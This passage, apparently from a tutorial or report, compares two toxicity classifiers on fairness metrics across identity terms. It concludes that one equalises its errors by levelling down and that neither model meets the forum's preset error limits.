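| FNED, listed terms | 0.20 | 0.02 | 0.08 |
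| Average of overall FPR and FNR | 16.5% | 27.5% | 10.5% |
| AUC, templated sentences | 0.92 | 0.80 | 0.96 |
| AUC, ordinary comments | 0.95 | 0.93 | 0.94 |
| Range of FPED over ten training runs | 0.38–0.49 | 0.02–0.07 | 0.10–0.19 |

X does clearly better than Y on the equality differences. It cuts FPED by 95%, its remaining gaps could all be due to chance, and its worst training run has a lower FPED than Y's best. But X achieves this largely by levelling down. It is more likely than before to flag harmless sentences about Muslims, women and Canadians, and it misses more abuse of every group. Y has lower false positive and false negative rates than X for all six terms. Even for gay people, where Y's gap is the largest among the listed terms, Y flags 14% of harmless sentences, compared with 26% for X.

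The results on held-out terms remove most of the remaining reason to prefer X. Its gap is one point for "gay" but 13 points for the held-out term "lesbian", about the same as Y's. X seems to have learned to treat the listed words alike without learning much about how people write about the groups. The forum should also repeat the test on real comments, because Jigsaw's mitigation of Perspective changed little on real comments except short ones.

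Suppose the forum had decided beforehand to choose the most accurate model with an FPR of at most 15% and an FNR of at most 20% for every term. X misses at least one limit for every term. Y meets both for five of the six terms but flags 22% of harmless sentences with "lesbian", so neither model is ready to use under the forum's rule.
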